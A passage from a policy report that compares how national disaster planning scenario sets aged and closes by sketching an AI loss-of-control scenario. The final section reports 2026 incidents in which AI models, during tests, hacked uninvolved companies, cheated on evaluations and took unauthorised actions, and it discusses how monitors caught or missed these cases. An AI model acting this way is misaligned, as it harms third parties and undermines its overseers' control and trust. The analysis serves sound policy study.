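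Such arrangements partly answer Mayer and Carafano's objection that nobody would pay for the capacity that extreme exercises call for. Manning pointed out, for instance, that the government did not have to own all the shelters, because the Red Cross and other charities could provide many. But states can borrow from their neighbours only when those neighbours are not facing the same emergency, and in a pandemic every state needs nurses at about the same time. The three hazards behind the Goal's cascading incident are all sudden and mostly regional, so a plan built on them could rely too heavily on outside help.

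Manning also made a good case for keeping some scenarios. He said that under the old all-hazards approach, planners had prepared to use all their capabilities for anything that might happen, but could not plan in detail without some idea of what they were worried about. He called Hurricane Sandy in 2012 one of the first tests of the new method but said it was too early for a full assessment.

FEMA's method still left states without the common measure that a shared list was meant to provide. In December 2025 GAO reported that selected states said they could meet from 12 to 90 per cent of their targets for responding to disasters. Since each state writes its own targets, the state at 90 per cent may be better prepared than the others, or it may have set easier targets.

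### The legal power to write new scenarios

FEMA could still issue a new national list without asking Congress. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress passed a reform act in October 2006, and section 645 of that act became section 745 of title 6 of the US Code. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, FEMA's administrator "may develop planning scenarios" in coordination with other federal agencies and the National Advisory Council, a body that advises the administrator. The section also covers revising and replacing them, and sets two criteria:

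1. The scenarios must reflect the relative risk of all hazards and illustrate the scope, magnitude and complexity of a broad range of them.
2. There must be as few scenarios as possible, while still enough to define the tasks and target capabilities needed to respond to all hazards.

The second criterion nearly matches the working group's own aim. The first would have required a different list, because the group had refused to rank events by risk. An administrator using the section today would have to explain, for example, why twelve attacks deserved a place and only three natural disasters did. The criteria require someone to compare the hazards, though not to give each scenario a probability.

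The word "may" leaves the decision to FEMA, and there is no public sign that it has ever issued a national set under this section. It has continued to write scenarios for narrower purposes, though. A forum post, *FEMA Pandemic Scenario*, quotes one from the agency's national threat and hazard assessment of July 2019, five months before the first reports of COVID-19. In the scenario, a new strain of influenza appears in the Washington area in early October. It kills hundreds of people within two weeks of the first confirmed case, and about 30 per cent of the population eventually becomes severely ill. The 2006 scenario, also an influenza pandemic, used 30 per cent for everyone who fell ill, including mild cases.

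### The missing scenario of attack by another state

A named list lets readers see what is missing. *Civil Defense in the 21st Century* (Thomas, Shelton and colleagues, August 2026) argues that the national preparedness system has no distinct planning scenario for military attack or coercion by another state, although adversaries have shown that they can sabotage American infrastructure and intend to do so. Thomas, Shelton and colleagues work for CNA, a research organisation that advises the US government and that paid for the report itself.

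They base their case on conditions that a hurricane plan does not include. The National Guard might be fighting overseas when states need it at home. An enemy might disrupt power, ports and communications nationwide for a long time while spreading false information. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, and the government has no authority to command most of them. Even Hurricane Helene, which struck six states in 2024, created more simultaneous demands for help than the coordinating bodies above state level were designed to handle. Thomas and colleagues recommended a national "total defense" plan, in which the armed forces, civilian government, companies and citizens share the work. They also recommended exercises that involve political leaders in long emergencies.

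This gap predates the end of the fifteen scenarios. Domestic Preparedness, or DomPrep, had already noted that none of them covered a large attack by another state. The closest was the cyberattack, whose perpetrators had a joint military and intelligence team. The 2011 risk assessment then made the omission part of its definitions by attributing every attack except the two cyberattacks to a "hostile non-state actor". Readers can see the gap in either list, but it is much harder to see in a table of 32 capabilities, where "mass care services" could refer to the victims of almost anything.

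Defenders of the all-hazards approach can reply that people without electricity need water, heat and medical care whether a storm or a foreign government cut the power. They can add that PPD-8 allows an annex for any threat with special requirements. Fugate's method also covers part of the danger, since planners who use it prepare for the largest credible impact, whatever the cause. Fugate (2017) criticised planners who prepare for the most likely event and hope for nothing worse, which he said works most of the time, "until it fails".

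FEMA has planned for one kind of state attack without restoring the list. BuzzFeed News' *The US Government Is Updating Its Nuclear Disaster Plans* describes a workshop where officials discussed shifting their planning from small terrorist devices to thermonuclear weapons used by states. Luis Garcia, who led the FEMA branch responsible, said it was looking at explosions of 100 to 1,000 kilotons. The earlier guidance had assumed 1 to 10 kilotons.

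The reply is stronger for supplies and services than for decisions, because an enemy state, unlike a storm, can watch the response and strike again, or offer to stop in return for concessions. Officials would have to decide whether to send troops abroad or keep them for relief work, and whether to tell the public what had failed or conceal it from the enemy. Under the test used for the requirements table, coercion by another state would probably add rows as well as raise numbers. That is a good reason to write the scenario, though FEMA could do so as an annex or an exercise without returning to a fixed national list.

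### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 President Trump ordered another change of method. The White House fact sheet on the executive order, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), says critical infrastructure policy would move from an "all-hazards" approach to a "risk-informed" one. The order also called for a review of national preparedness policies and a National Risk Register to identify, describe and measure risks to the nation's infrastructure and its users. BillTrack50's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* gives deadlines of 90 days for a National Resilience Strategy, 180 for the policy reviews and 240 for the register.

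The strategy was therefore due in June 2025, but Trump issued it on 23 June 2026, according to the White House's *Presidential Message on National Preparedness Month* (2026). The register was due in November 2025, but the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) describes the register's implementation as still to come, and there has been no public sign of a finished register since.

The strategy goes further than the fact sheet and says the all-hazards approach to risk "has reached the limit of its utility". It calls for realistic, quantified assessments in place of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Taken literally, this would rule out the maximum of maximums, but the strategy also directs the federal government to focus on events that no state can manage alone, which are the extreme ones. A register could rank those events by risk, but FEMA would still have to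 assume a particular disaster to work out how much shelter or transport to arrange.

The contrast between "all-hazards" and "risk-informed" is also less sharp than the strategy suggests. The 2011 assessment estimated frequencies and consequences and concluded from them that the country needed an all-hazards approach. The risk estimates were supposed to guide spending on capabilities useful against many hazards. The system's weakness was that few people outside the federal government could see the estimates. If the new register is public, it could correct this.

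A president also cannot drop the all-hazards approach entirely, because the 2006 act requires the national preparedness system to prepare the country for all hazards. The strategy mentions neither PPD-8 nor the core capabilities, and it did not immediately replace them. Two months later, Thomas and colleagues still described the National Preparedness Goal as the basis for federal grant priorities, training and exercises.

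The FEMA Review Council, which Trump created in January 2025 to examine the agency, approved its final report on 7 May 2026, after several extensions. According to a Congressional Research Service summary, the report proposes raising the cost threshold for federal help with rebuilding, paying states a lump sum after a disaster instead of reimbursing each project, reducing FEMA's staff and changing flood insurance. None of the proposals in the summary concerns planning scenarios.

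The report then went to the president. Ors (2026) told city governments in *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy* that its recommendations would give states and local authorities more responsibility for disasters. The council wanted the changes phased in over two to three years. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s FEMA Council Backs Overhaul of Disaster Response* (2026) reported that at least half of the recommendations required Congress to act.

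If states do take on more of the work, they will have more reason to want common planning assumptions, because each will have to decide how much to buy and how much help to expect from its neighbours. Section 745 would allow FEMA to supply those assumptions. But the law requires FEMA to coordinate with the National Advisory Council, and Trump dismissed all of its members at about the time he set up the review.

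## How other fixed scenario sets have aged

If FEMA issued a new national list under section 745, it would eventually go out of date too, unless it came with better arrangements for revision than the fifteen scenarios had. Other governments and regulators have used similar lists for decades. The British government keeps a register of national emergencies, the Pentagon sizes its forces against standard war scenarios, the Federal Reserve tests large banks against a hypothetical recession, and nuclear regulators judge power plants by a standard set of accidents.

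Officials revised some of these sets far more often than the fifteen scenarios, but they tended to update the numbers and keep the same kind of event. British planners raised the death toll in their pandemic scenario but still assumed influenza. The Federal Reserve wrote a new recession scenario each year, and interest rates fell or stayed low in every one. Missing types of event are harder to notice than an old census figure because each new edition looks current.

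### The British risk register

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of British government departments, compiles a confidential assessment of the emergencies the country might face over the next few years. Since 2008 it has also published a shorter version, the National Risk Register. For each emergency, the responsible department writes a reasonable worst case, which is the most severe version it considers plausible enough to plan for. Police forces, hospitals and councils use these cases in the local risk assessments that a 2004 law requires of them. The Cabinet Office revised the confidential assessment every year at first and later every two or three years, so the British set had an owner and regular revisions, which the fifteen scenarios lacked.

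The UK's 2017 risk register contained a serious mistake about pandemics. It said an influenza pandemic could make up to half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. A separate entry for emerging infectious diseases, such as SARS and Ebola, projected several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths. Neither entry described COVID-19, an emerging disease on the scale of an influenza pandemic, which had killed more than 230,000 people in the UK by the end of 2023. Planners who relied on the entry for emerging diseases would have expected a few specialist hospital units to cope, and the antiviral drugs stockpiled for influenza were useless against a coronavirus.

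The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1* (2024), compares the reasonable worst cases in the assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019. Over those years, projected deaths from pandemic influenza rose from 750,000 to 820,000, but nobody added another kind of pandemic.

NHS Providers (2024), which represents hospital and ambulance services in England, listed the inquiry's main criticisms. Planners relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and concentrated on dealing with the disease's effects instead of preventing its spread. These two faults are probably connected. The worst case assumed that the government did nothing to slow the disease, so planners took the number of patients as given and asked how to cope with them. The American nuclear scenario, which left out sheltering, had a similar flaw. The inquiry also found that officials had not adequately considered how one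 emergency can set off others, and that the strategy for dealing with the risk was not connected closely enough to the risk assessment.

Influenza was a sensible choice for the top of the list because it had caused four pandemics in about a hundred years, while coronaviruses had caused none. But it was a mistake to treat influenza, the most likely cause of a pandemic, as the only one worth planning for at that scale.

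The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the British government and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios. The Cabinet Office had already begun to change its method. The 2023 register replaced "pandemic influenza" with a general entry for pandemics, assessed accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two, and described variations on many of its scenarios. But its main pandemic scenario was still a respiratory disease that infected half the population and killed about 840,000 people.

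By January 2025 the Cabinet Office had also replaced the fixed cycle with updates to individual risks as the evidence changed. The UK government has since said that it made significant changes to its crisis structures in response to the inquiry, and in July 2025 it published a Resilience Action Plan. Continuous updating should help with risks that people are already watching, because nobody has to wait two years to correct a figure. It may be worse for neglected risks, because nobody has to reread their entries by a set date anymore.

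### The Pentagon's standard wars

In 1993 a review under Les Aspin, the defence secretary, concluded that the United States should be able to fight two major regional wars at nearly the same time. The review's examples were an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and a North Korean invasion of South Korea. For the rest of the decade the armed forces used this standard to justify the number of divisions, ships and aircraft they needed. It was easy to explain to Congress, and it helped officials decide which forces to keep after the Cold War. But American troops were then mostly on smaller missions, in places such as Somalia, Bosnia and Kosovo. The Hart-Rudman Commission, a panel on national security, complained that the two-war standard did not produce the forces such missions needed.

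Donald Rumsfeld, who became defence secretary in 2001, told planners to think about how an enemy might fight instead of naming the enemy and the war. By 2009 his successor, Robert Gates, had gone back to scenarios about specific countries. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009) argued that this was dangerous and listed events that planners had failed to foresee, including the Gulf War, Kosovo, the September 11 attacks, the Iraqi insurgency and the revival of the Taliban. The last two are poor evidence because they happened after Rumsfeld had changed the method. The magazine's publisher is an association that supports the Air Force, and Gates was limiting the Air Force's fighter fleet at the time. The article's conclusion that planners need a mixture of the two approaches is more convincing than the examples it lists.

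Rumsfeld still made some use of common scenarios. In 2002 the Defense Department created a process called Support for Strategic Analysis, for much the same reason that the Homeland Security Council wrote its list two years later. According to GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019), each armed service had been using its own assumptions, which tended to favour the forces it already wanted. This left the secretary with no objective way to choose between, say, more ships for the Navy and more fighters for the Air Force.

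Under the new process, three offices each wrote a document about every important threat. The policy office described the threat in a planning scenario, the Joint Staff explained how American forces would respond and with which major units, and a cost-analysis office then estimated in detail the numbers and types of units required. The services had to start from these documents when they worked out their budgets.

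The most detailed documents each took one to two years to produce for a single threat, and the cost-analysis office stopped writing new ones in 2012. The military services still wanted the detail for their computer models, so some of it moved into the Joint Staff's documents, which then also became slow to produce. The Joint Staff stopped writing those in 2015 and retired all existing ones in March 2018. Several of the planning scenarios no longer reflected current military objectives or the adversaries' capabilities.

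The services kept using the old documents because they had to base their budgets on something. Some updated the intelligence estimates themselves. This made their analyses more accurate, but the department lost the main benefit of a shared list, which was being able to compare results across services.

The money at stake made revision harder. GAO reported that the services had used their part in writing the documents to make sure the forces they favoured were included. They were reluctant to do or share analysis that might show they needed something different. They also rarely checked what would happen if an assumption was wrong. For example, all four services assumed their units would be highly ready for war, although GAO had found in 2018 that restoring readiness would take four years or more.

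GAO recommended that the department decide which documents it needed and keep them current, require the services to examine alternatives, and find a way to compare forces across the services. The department agreed, though GAO pointed out that earlier attempts at reform had failed. The policy office cannot let the scenarios lapse, because unlike FEMA, which "may" develop planning scenarios, it has a legal duty to do so. Congress restated that duty in the defence act for 2019.

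In *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process*, a RAND study for the Army, Mazarr, Best and colleagues (2019) were less critical. They judged that the process was not "broken" and gave senior leaders useful insight, but that it adapted too slowly and tended to settle on a single approved version of each war. They also explained how scenarios that began as illustrations can become definitive. Detailed scenarios are expensive, so planners write only a few, and after so many offices have negotiated the assumptions, nobody wants to reopen them. Mazarr and colleagues suggested setting up a small team to produce rough scenarios constantly. Senior leaders would pick three or four for closer study, and the department would pay for full detail only where it seemed worthwhile.

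### Davis's case for a space of scenarios

Paul Davis of RAND wanted planners to vary a scenario's assumptions together and test each proposed force against all the variations. He called a standard scenario a "point scenario" because it is one point in a large space of possible wars. Six assumptions that can each take three values produce 3⁶, or 729, cases, and a standard scenario covers one of them.

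An invented example shows why this can change a decision. Suppose an analyst varies the warning time (4, 10 or 20 days), the size of the enemy army (10, 20 or 30 divisions) and the use of local bases (full, partial or none), which gives 27 cases. The standard scenario is 10 days of warning, 20 enemy divisions and full use of the bases.

| | Force A: heavy ground units | Force B: long-range aircraft and stored equipment |
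|---|---|---|
| Standard scenario | Wins in 20 days | Wins in 30 days |
| Cases won, out of 27 | 6 | 18 |
| When it loses | Less than 10 days' warning, or anything short of full use of the bases | Enemy has 30 divisions |

Force A is better in the standard scenario, but across the full range of scenarios its success depends on two favourable conditions that an enemy would try hard to prevent. Force B is slower but wins three times as many cases.

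The pattern of failures is more useful than the count of successes. It shows that Force A needs a way to fight without local bases and that Force B needs help against a very large army. The count is not a probability, because the 27 cases are not equally likely, and an analyst could raise Force B's count by adding more small enemy armies.

The method is also limited to simple, fast models, because nobody can run a detailed simulation of a whole war hundreds of times for every option. Mazarr and colleagues warned that planning for many futures can inflate requirements, encourage spending on implausible threats and make it harder to set priorities.

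The space also contains only the assumptions that somebody thought to vary. An analyst who runs 729 versions of a tank invasion will still not find an insurgency. Somebody therefore has to choose a range of different conflicts before the analyst can use Davis's method to vary each one. Davis, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, credited the capabilities approach with "encouraging prudent worrying" about needs beyond the obvious threats. His method helps planners do this systematically within a scenario, but it offers less help in thinking of a new one.

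Planners could have applied this approach to the fifteen scenarios with modest extra effort. For the earthquake, they could have kept the same scenario and headings but varied how long the port stayed closed and how many nurses came to work, then checked which arrangements for moving patients still worked.

### Bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, must rewrite its main scenario every year. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, Congress required it to test whether large banks had enough capital to survive a bad economy. Capital is, roughly, shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and regulators measure it as a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The Fed's rules require it to give banks each year's scenario by 15 February, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). The scenario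 specifies how 28 variables, such as unemployment and house prices, develop in a severe recession. The Fed then uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses.

Since 2020 the result has helped determine how much capital each bank must hold:

stress capital buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest capital ratio in the test + four quarters of planned dividends

The buffer is the fall in a bank's capital ratio during the test plus its planned dividends as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and it cannot be lower than 2.5 per cent. If a bank's ratio falls from 12 to 9 per cent and it plans dividends worth 0.5 per cent, its buffer is 3.5 per cent. It has to hold this on top of a basic minimum of 4.5 per cent, and the very largest banks have to hold more. The fifteen scenarios never had such a direct consequence for emergency planners.

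A legal deadline and large consequences have kept the numbers in the Federal Reserve's stress tests up to date, but the kind of event they describe has changed much less. The Fed models its severe scenario on American recessions since the Second World War, in which unemployment typically rose while inflation and interest rates fell. In nearly every test since 2015, the scenario's unemployment rate has peaked at about 10 per cent.

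Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank had grown so quickly that it had not yet taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. But the severe scenarios of the preceding years assumed low interest rates and would not have exposed its vulnerability to rising ones. The Fed has since added exploratory scenarios, including one in which inflation and interest rates rise. Because these scenarios do not affect any bank's capital requirement, the Fed can vary them more easily, but banks can also ignore them more easily.

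A bank can also arrange its business to suit a known test. If the Fed's models underestimate the risk of one kind of loan, a bank that knows this can make more such loans without having to hold enough extra capital. It can also buy loss protection that lasts only until the test is over. The Fed therefore kept much of the detail of its models secret, though it published the scenarios and a general description of the models.

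Banks objected to the secrecy and sued in 2024, complaining, according to Hintze (2026), that the Fed's opaque models produced volatile results. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models' full equations and to seek public comment every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. In the staff memo behind the plan, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) argued that outsiders would find errors, banks could plan better, and the public would have more reason to consider the tests fair. They acknowledged that disclosure might lead banks to rely on the same models, or delay changes while risks built up in areas the test treated leniently.

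Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had previously led its bank supervision, opposed the plan. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that it would turn the test into "an ossified exercise". He expected banks to object only to whatever raised their capital requirements, so each round of comments would tend to make the test easier. He also expected banks to invest less in studying their own risks and more in tailoring their management to the Fed's test.

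Barr calculated that the proposed models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in recent tests, or roughly $115 billion. The staff expected a new revenue model to offset most of the increase. Barr doubted the offset would last, because that model relied partly on the banking industry's own estimates.

The evidence since then supports parts of Barr's argument. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* records only five comments. The final scenarios, which the Fed released in February (Federal Reserve, 2026), were substantially similar to the proposals, so there was no sign that comments had weakened them in the first year. But the Fed also left each bank's capital buffer unchanged until 2027, when it could use models that took public comments into account. In *Statements on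 Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) called this the stagnation he had predicted, with buffers frozen at "outdated levels". He was right that the 2026 results would not affect requirements. However, the Fed chose this pause while it was changing systems, so the pause does not prove that yearly comment will always cause delay.

Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the banks' combined capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any test since the 2020 reform. Whether the banks were stronger or the test was easier cannot be determined from the total alone. Barr had warned that changes to the models had reduced the test's severity.

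The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported that the Fed would seek comments on scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. According to 鲍's Chinese financial news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the averaging starts in 2028, and the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Averaging makes planning easier because requirements move less. But, as with the fifteen scenarios, it slows the response to new dangers, because a danger that appears in one year's test will at first count for only half as much.

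Fitting to the test is less of a worry in emergency planning, because disclosing a scenario does harm mainly where passing the test is much easier than being prepared. Training more nurses for a known pandemic scenario also helps a hospital in other emergencies, whereas a bank that moves risky assets off its books for one day gains almost nothing except a better test result.

### The small leak at Three Mile Island

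American nuclear regulators have long required power plants to withstand a set of "design-basis accidents". To get a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a plant's owner must show that its safety systems can cope with them. In the 1970s, the large-break accident received the most attention. In this accident, the biggest pipe in the cooling system snaps in two, and the reactor loses its cooling water so quickly that operators have little time to act. Automatic pumps have to flood the core with emergency water.

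The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, developed slowly. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators thought it had closed. Another instrument seemed to show that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically as designed. About half of the core melted.

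President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that designers had paid little attention to how people and machines would interact in a fast-changing, confusing accident. It suggested that the focus on large breaks might explain this, since the design "ignored the needs of operators" in a slow accident with a small leak. The commission agreed that a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage.

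The operators' training was inadequate and made the accident worse. The Kemeny Commission found that it nevertheless met the NRC's requirements and that the plant's candidates had scored above the national average in licensing examinations. A regulator who looked only at the scores would have had no reason to worry about the plant.

The list of accidents also gave the industry a reason to resist better equipment. The NRC had considered requiring more instruments for diagnosing accidents as early as 1975. The Kemeny Commission reported that an industry group opposed this partly because the instruments would cover accidents beyond the design basis. The plant therefore lacked a control-room display of the full range of core temperatures, which might have shown the operators that the core was overheating.

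This case exposes a weakness in the maximum rule described earlier, under which a country that can meet the largest demand can also meet smaller ones. The large break requires the most pumping capacity, but the small leak is harder to diagnose because the operators have hours in which to misunderstand the problem and make it worse. A requirements table with rows only for pumps and pipes would have shown the small leak as redundant. The table also needed a row for diagnosis, where the small leak would have set the standard.

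Some people had noticed the danger in time. A federal study in 1975 found that small leaks contributed more to the risk of a melted core than large breaks did, and in 1977 a similar valve stuck open at a plant in Ohio without serious damage. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, which reviewed eight investigations, found that the NRC had known about many of the problems for some time but had considered most of them unimportant, given its approach to licensing.

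The accident brought changes that the NRC had not made on its own. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, describes the commission's recommendations for industry standards of excellence and accredited training. Before the end of the year, the industry founded an institute to set such standards. The design-basis accidents remained, but plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to what the instruments showed, such as an overheated core, without first deciding which accident on the list they were facing.

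### Germany's coronavirus scenario

German officials avoided the British mistake about influenza but gained little from doing so. A 2009 law requires the federal government to analyse national risks with the states and to report to parliament every year. For the 2012 report, the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, led an analysis of a pandemic caused by an invented coronavirus called Modi-SARS. The government sent the analysis to parliament, which printed it in January 2013.

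In the scenario, the virus passes from animals to people in Asia, and travellers bring it to Germany. It spreads in three waves over three years because no vaccine is available until the end. The authorities close schools and cancel large events. Hospitals cannot treat everyone who needs care, and manufacturers cannot meet the demand for protective equipment and disinfectant.

The scenario was far too severe. About one in ten patients die, causing at least 7.5 million deaths, while COVID-19 killed fewer than 200,000 people in Germany in its first three years. The analysis also classed the event as one expected once in 100 to 1,000 years. An official who read it might reasonably have considered it remote, or too terrible to prepare for. But the need for masks depends mainly on how many people fall ill and how many staff treat them, so there would have been a shortage even if the scenario's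 virus had killed far fewer patients.

The law required the government to write the report but did not require anyone to act on it. The states were responsible for most disaster protection and much of public health, and the analysis gave them no deadline, budget or quantity of equipment to buy. In the spring of 2020, German clinics and care homes ran short of masks and gowns. That June, the federal government decided to create a national reserve of protective equipment.

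The analysis may have influenced officials in ways that left little trace, for instance by helping them recognise the danger sooner in early 2020. Even so, the shortage of masks shows that its most practical warning had not led to enough preparation.

### Rules that keep a set current

A named owner is clearly not enough, since the Cabinet Office, the NRC and the German government were all responsible for their scenarios. Regular revision helps with the figures, but the British assessments show that an office can revise a list on schedule and still miss the same kind of event for years. Officials have to vary more than the numbers to find what is missing, and the evidence suggests that they seldom do this until after a disaster.

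People can ignore a good scenario when nothing depends on it, as in Germany, but when a budget or a capital requirement does, its users have a strong reason to keep it favourable to themselves. The Fed has handled this better than the Pentagon so far, probably because it writes the scenario itself and has a legal deadline, whereas the Pentagon sought agreement from the services whose budgets were at stake. The Fed's new comment process gives banks more influence, and how much they use it will become clear over the next few tests.

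Six sets are too few to separate the effect of one rule from another, and the agencies differ in many other ways. With that caution, the comparison looks like this:

| Scenario set | Named owner | Fixed revision date | Varied parameters | Consequences for users | How it aged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen US scenarios | None after the working group | None | Two versions of the pandemic; one of most others | Indirect, through plans, exercises and grants | Froze in 2006; dropped as the basis of planning in 2011 |
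| British risk register | Cabinet Office, with a department for each risk | Every one to three years until the change to continuous updating | One worst case for each risk; more variations since 2023 | Local agencies must assess risks, but no funding depends on the result | Figures renewed; influenza assumption stayed until after COVID-19 |
| Pentagon scenarios | Three offices jointly | None for the scenarios | Rarely, despite Davis's advice | Large: the services use them to justify budgets | Out of date by 2018 but still in use |
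| Federal Reserve stress tests | Federal Reserve Board | 15 February every year | Figures change yearly; the main scenario is always a recession | Large: results help set capital requirements | Renewed every year, though narrow in kind |
| Nuclear design-basis accidents | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None | Several accidents, with most attention on large breaks | Large: a plant needs them for its licence | Neglected slow accidents until Three Mile Island |
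| German risk analyses | Federal government, with the states | Yearly report to parliament | New subjects in successive reports | None | Right kind of pandemic, little preparation |

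## Writing an AI loss-of-control scenario in the same format

None of the fifteen scenarios involves an artificial intelligence (AI) system that people cannot stop. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed that the U.S. federal government prepare for three AI risks, including loss of control. Applying the 2004 working group's rules and template is one way to test that proposal, because it shows what a planner would need to know about such an event and how much of that information anyone can supply.

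### What the term covers

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems, and people could get control back only at enormous cost or not at all. General-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. This is the closest thing to an official definition, because more than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

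This definition is narrow enough to exclude a chatbot that threatens a user, because its operator can still turn it off. Bengio and colleagues also set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose the ability to make them. An emergency planner would have to leave that out anyway, because there is no event to respond to. The 2011 national risk assessment excluded slow trends for the same reason.

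Other definitions are wider. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree and notes that a chatbot getting round one of its guardrails would technically count. The choice of definition matters in arguments about the risk. It is easy to show that loss of control in the wide sense has already happened and that loss of control in the narrow sense would be a catastrophe, but these claims are about different events.

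Even the narrow definition covers both cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" and cases where it is "impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) builds its response framework on this distinction. A planning scenario can help officials decide which losses to accept in order to regain control, but if regaining it is impossible, the scenario can only help people prevent the event or live with the result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, since enough disruption would have the same effect. This makes the planner's job easier, because a scenario about disrupted services does not have to explain the AI system's goals.

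### The dispute over likelihood

According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others find them implausible, because they expect AI systems never to acquire the necessary abilities or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues give no probability. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. Loss of control requires a system that is able to undermine control, tends to use that ability, and has enough access to do harm.

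This dispute would not have kept the event off the original list. The working group required scenarios to be credible, not likely, and it included attacks although it knew of no terrorist group that had the weapons. Including the event on a list written under section 745 would be harder to justify, because the law requires scenarios to reflect the relative risk of all hazards, and nobody can estimate the frequency of loss of control even to an order of magnitude. FEMA could describe the risk in words, as the 2011 assessment did for severe solar storms.

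In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 per cent chance of AI matching or surpassing human abilities within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plans. This argument is too broad, because it would justify including any event that was terrible enough, however unlikely. The working group's rules are more demanding, since the event must also give responders something new to do.

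### What the 2026 incidents show

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked it on 11 July. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems on their own from start to finish. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington security think tank, notes that no human directed the intrusion, that the models were trying to cheat on the test, and that the companies detected and repaired the damage.

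Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own records and disclosed three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and it later found a fourth. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

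Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) examines the company's own cases in detail. The models were told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The tests also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it then got into a security company's database. Another model attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

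Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they kept pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm. In a simulated version of such a test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

None of these cases was a loss of control by the 2026 definition. Each of Anthropic's cases involved a single model working on its assigned task. The company found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the task and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Its account gives no sign that anyone had trouble stopping them. These findings do not cover the Meta, Google or OpenAI models, which may have behaved differently.

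The incidents weaken one of the sceptics' arguments, that AI systems were unlikely to acquire the relevant abilities. The models involved worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time and broke into real companies. Sceptics can still argue that the hardest abilities, such as surviving a determined effort to shut a system down, are missing.

The evidence on monitoring is mixed. Anthropic's first search missed one of its incidents, which took place in January 2026, and the company found it only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, but a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

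Anthropic was also judging its own products, and its judgement changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and in September it blamed the models' behaviour as well. It has agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigate independently. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that any AI agent had hacked a third party. A configuration error cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

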